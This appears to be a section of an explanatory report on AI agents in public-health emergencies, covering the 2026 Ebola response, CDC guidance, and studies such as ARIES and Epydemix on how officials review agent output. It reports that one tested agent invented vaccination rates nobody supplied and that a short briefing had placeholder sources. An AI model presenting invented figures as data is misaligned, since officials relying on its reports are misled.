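Suppose a governor needs a briefing in half an hour. An agent could draft it in ten minutes, but if an expert needs an hour to check the draft, the guidance suggests not using the agent. That is cautious, because the expert would then have to write the briefing in the same half hour, and a hurried human briefing can also be wrong. The rule makes most sense where officials would otherwise use an existing plan that someone has already checked.

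The advice is based on a trial of the tools available in 2025. The Epydemix controls partly address the objection to modelling, because tested code does the calculations. The CDC also does not always keep to its own limits. It reserves interpreting laws for professionals, yet one of its sample prompts asks the tool to decide whether the agency may accept the terms of an agreement. The CDC's companion document, *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, tells agencies to define permitted uses, prohibited uses and expectations for human review.

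*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that in exploratory research AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. It says human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The technical report behind this line of work, the centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes working prototypes that extract facts from outbreak notices. It lists invented facts, opaque reasoning and slow updating among the limits of language models. This research covers gathering information about outbreaks, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose the right response.

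### What responders used against Ebola

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows what agencies use under real pressure. By mid-November it had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), a joint statement by the United Nations and Africa's disease-control agency.

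Community health workers went door to door and recorded symptoms, recoveries and deaths in notebooks. Responders digitised the notes and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse them. A situation report now takes an hour instead of a day, according to Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026). Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian version of the story, adds that the analysis identified possible clusters, and that authorities could then send medical supplies early to high-risk areas.

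This use in a real emergency affected supplies, but the software informed the officials, who still decided what to send. The one-hour figure is a WHO official's description rather than a measured comparison, so it doesn't show how much checking took place. The notes also covered only people health workers had reached, so a faster summary would still miss infections that nobody recorded. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred in the community, a sign, according to the joint statement, that responders were finding infections too late.

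Most of the other digital tools in the response also detect or organise information. ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) describes a system that scans news and social media for signs of disease, a platform for sorting alerts, and shared databases of laboratory results. WHO's Africa office credits this kind of work with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that the office also launched a platform with a chatbot that officials can question about health threats. Elsewhere, experts review outbreak reports drafted by a language model for BEACON, a monitoring service described in Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool Powered by AI*.

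| Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Situation reports from field notes (Claude, in the Ebola response) | In use in an emergency |
| Draft outbreak reports for expert review (BEACON) | In use |
| Literature and policy research (CDC) | In use for selected tasks |
| Extracting facts from outbreak notices (Joint Research Centre) | Working prototypes |
| Running epidemic models (Epydemix) | Public software, tested on invented scenarios |
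| Drafting response tasks (EpiPlanAgent) | Tested by professionals on scenarios |
| Choosing restrictions (the simulated mayor) | Simulation only |

Agents that draft a whole response plan, or decide on their own where emergency supplies should go, still seem to be at the testing stage.

### More help, or more to read?

Agents could give officials more time for judgment by checking other systems' work. In the example of 600 deliveries, the official has time to check 100. An agent could compare the stock record for every delivery with recent orders and show the official any conflicts. Suppose it flagged 60 deliveries, including 24 of the 30 errors, and each took two minutes to judge. The official could catch all 24 in two hours, compared with 20 in a full day of ranked checks. The agent would still miss a broken freezer that nobody had reported, but the official would have eight hours left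 for phone calls.

However, agents can produce text much faster than anyone can check it. In *ARIES*, Wattamwar and Akwafuo (2026) put the same question about mpox to versions of an agent team that ran on different language models. One version returned 323 words and 3 sources, and another returned 2,962 words and 20 sources. At 240 words a minute, the longer briefing takes about 12 minutes to read, and spending three minutes checking each source adds an hour. A briefing of that length for each of the 67 health zones in the Congolese outbreak would take a reviewer about 80 hours. Officials who can't spare that time may trust whatever looks thorough, which is a form of automation bias.

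Asking for shorter briefings doesn't solve the problem. One briefing from the version that wrote least had placeholders instead of links in its source list. It also described emerging community transmission outside the countries where mpox usually spreads, while the long briefing reported only limited evidence of sustained transmission there. Wattamwar and Akwafuo preferred the long version for its detail and sources, but that doesn't show it was more accurate.

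A second agent can help check the first agent's work if it has different information or different weaknesses. In the ARIES design, a manager agent looks for contradictions among the other agents' findings. When every agent used the same older model, the researchers suspected that the manager accepted the first answer it received. The Joint Research Centre found that combining several different models made its fact extraction more reliable. A second agent might be useful for checking an allocation if it is given the delivery records but not the first agent's plan.

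Several of these studies used models that are now far behind the best available. EpiPlanAgent ran on DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and the shortest ARIES briefing came from GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 would very likely omit fewer required actions and handle sources better, so the scores in those studies understate what an agency could get now. The Epydemix tests, from July 2026, better show what remains difficult. That agent handled the technical work well but had to invent vaccination rates that nobody had supplied. A stronger model might ask for the missing rate or label it as a guess, but only someone who knows the country's clinics can supply the right figure.

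As models improve, reviewers also take longer to find each error. If one plan in five has a serious fault and a full check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who catches every fault will find one every 100 minutes on average. If only one plan in 50 has a serious fault, finding each one takes nearly 17 hours. Checking every line of every plan then becomes hard to justify, and reviewers will probably pay less attention.

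An official would use the time better by first checking whatever the rest of the plan depends on. The agent could list its main facts and assumptions at the top, give a source for each, and clearly mark anything it had guessed. The official might spend ten minutes on five of these and another five minutes on the actions that would be hardest to undo. In the Italian example, the official would first check the figure of 594,000 vaccinations a day.
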